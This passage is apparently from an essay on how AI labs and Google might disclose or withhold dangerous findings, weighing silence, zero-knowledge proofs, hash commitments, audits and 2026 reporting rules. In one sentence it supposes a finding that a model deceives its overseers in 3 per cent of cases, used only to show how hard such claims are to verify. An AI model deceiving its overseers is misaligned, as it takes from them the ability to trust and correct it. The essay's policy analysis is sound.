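Google's experiment could instead be read as an argument for complete silence over partial disclosure, because all of Gidney's objections are to announcing a secret rather than to having one. If Google had said nothing, it would not have inspired a contest, shown that a more efficient attack was possible, or identified anyone to threaten.

Complete silence has worked before. GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography classified for over two decades, and German physicists never learned that Columbia had found carbon to be a suitable moderator. But GCHQ's silence didn't stop American academics from having the same idea about six years later. If Google had stayed silent about its more efficient attack, its earlier paper on multiplication would still have been public. Someone else might have found the same attack and kept it secret too, while bitcoin users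 planned their defences around a resource estimate that was ten times too high.

History is also a poor guide to how often complete silence works. Secrets that nobody ever revealed are missing from the record, which makes silence look less effective than it is, but so are rediscoveries that rivals kept secret, which has the opposite effect.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less than Google had. They confirmed that they had reported weaknesses in current cryptography to the US government, but they gave no proof and kept secret the resources an attack would need. Both companies endorsed the view of Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the findings gives defenders only a limited time to prepare, and they can't use that time unless someone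 warns them.

The choice should therefore depend largely on whether others can act on a warning. Bitcoin users can move to new cryptography, so Google had a good reason to warn them. If A's cheap training method mainly made models better at harmful tasks that nobody knew how to defend against, an announcement would help rivals look for the method, while defenders could do little in response. A would do better to warn only a few trusted people privately.

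### What an AI lab could prove

A zero-knowledge proof needs a precise statement and a program that can check it in a reasonable time. Some AI results qualify. For example, a lab could show that a proof checker such as Lean accepts its mathematical proof, that an algorithm gives correct answers within a certain number of steps, or that a secret input makes a particular program crash.

These results may also be the hardest to keep secret, because an AI agent can use a similar checking program to search for them. It can try thousands of changes and keep those that bring it closer to the target. Long and colleagues take their contest as evidence that open searches with AI agents work on problems like these. A lab that publishes a proof also tells everyone what score to aim for.

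Many AI findings can't be checked quickly. Suppose A claims that its method cuts the cost of training by two thirds. To verify this directly, B would have to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare them. A could in principle prove that a secret training run had produced a model with a certain score, but B still couldn't tell whether the method was responsible. A might have used better data, or compared the model with a deliberately weak one.

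Such a proof would also take an enormous amount of computation. Google's program ran for several billion steps. A language model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 trillion arithmetic operations to write a 1,000-word answer, tens of thousands of times more than Google's program. A training run of 10^24 operations is another five billion times larger. Proof systems designed for neural networks are more efficient than Google's general-purpose one, but not nearly enough to make up the difference for a large training run.

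A could demonstrate a model's abilities without using cryptography. B could choose new problems whose answers are easy to check and ask A to solve them within an hour. If A succeeded, B would learn that A has some way of solving them, but not whether A used the new method, an ordinary model with far more computing power, or a team of experts.

Findings about safety and biology are even harder to verify without publishing them. A claim that a model deceives its overseers in 3 per cent of cases depends on how the researchers set up the cases and what they counted as deception. No program can confirm from a file that a new virus spreads easily, since someone would have to do the laboratory work. People have to see the evidence to evaluate such claims.

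### Reporting to somebody others trust

An auditor can read the methods, question the researchers and repeat an experiment, so a private report can cover results that no short program can check. But B has to trust the auditor, and A has to trust the auditor with the secret.

A could reduce the first problem by combining a private report with a commitment. It would post the hash of its file and give the file to the auditor, who would publicly confirm that the hash matches and that A's general description is accurate. If A later published the file, B could check whether the auditor had told the truth, so an auditor who expected publication would have more reason to be careful.

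At the time of writing, developers of the most advanced models face four main reporting arrangements, most of which concern models rather than research.

| Arrangement | What a developer shows | Does it reach unpublished research? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the US government, under a June 2026 executive order | Leading models, up to 30 days before release | No, only models that the company plans to release |
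| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, to outside auditors | Not yet clear |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, to a state office | It reaches unreleased models, but not research methods as such |
| The European Union's code of practice and AI Act | A report on a model's risks and, on request, documents on how the developer trained it | Only methods used in models covered by the rules |

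Early access is voluntary. A company that uses a model internally and never plans to release it has nothing to submit. If A used its method only in such a model, the government would learn nothing about the method through early access.

The White House accord is voluntary too. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027. The auditors might read a company's dangerous discoveries, which would show them what it is withholding, or they might only check that it has a procedure for handling such discoveries.

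SB 53 is binding on large developers and covers more of what happens inside them. Besides providing the risk summaries, they have to report serious safety incidents, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. But a developer can describe the risk from an internal model in a summary without explaining how it trained the model. A promising method that A had tested only in small experiments wouldn't need to appear in the summary.

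The European rules come closest to covering methods. The AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a general-purpose model and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. A would therefore have to describe its method once it used the method in a model sold in Europe. But the Act generally exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so A could keep the method to itself as long as it used the method only in experiments.

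A duty limited to models would also have missed the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, because they were mathematical findings. To cover such discoveries, a law would have to specify which ones a lab must report and how soon. Such a law is difficult to write because nobody can list dangerous discoveries before someone makes them.

### What none of these methods can show

Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and audits can all help an organization show that it has a particular unpublished result, but none of them can show that it has no others. To show that, the organization would have to account for every computer it uses and everything its staff know.

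Cryptography can help with part of this. A could publish a hash of its research log every week, and later prove that no entry in the log describes forbidden work. The hashes would stop A from quietly changing or deleting old entries, but not from leaving an experiment out. B could check the log against how many chips A owns and how much electricity they use, which would make a large omission risky. A test on eight chips, or an idea that one researcher never wrote down, would still go undetected.

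If A and B have agreed to withhold dangerous results, A can prove that it has one to get credit for its restraint, but B also learns from the proof that the result is possible. Under a pact to share, A could prove that it has one minor result, disclose it and keep quiet about a better one. Under a pact to abstain, A could be admitting a breach by proving that it has the forbidden result, and a lab that has kept the pact has no such result.

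Google's proof has the same limit. It showed that Google had a circuit with "at most" 1,175 logical qubits, which would have been just as true if Google had also been hiding one with 900.
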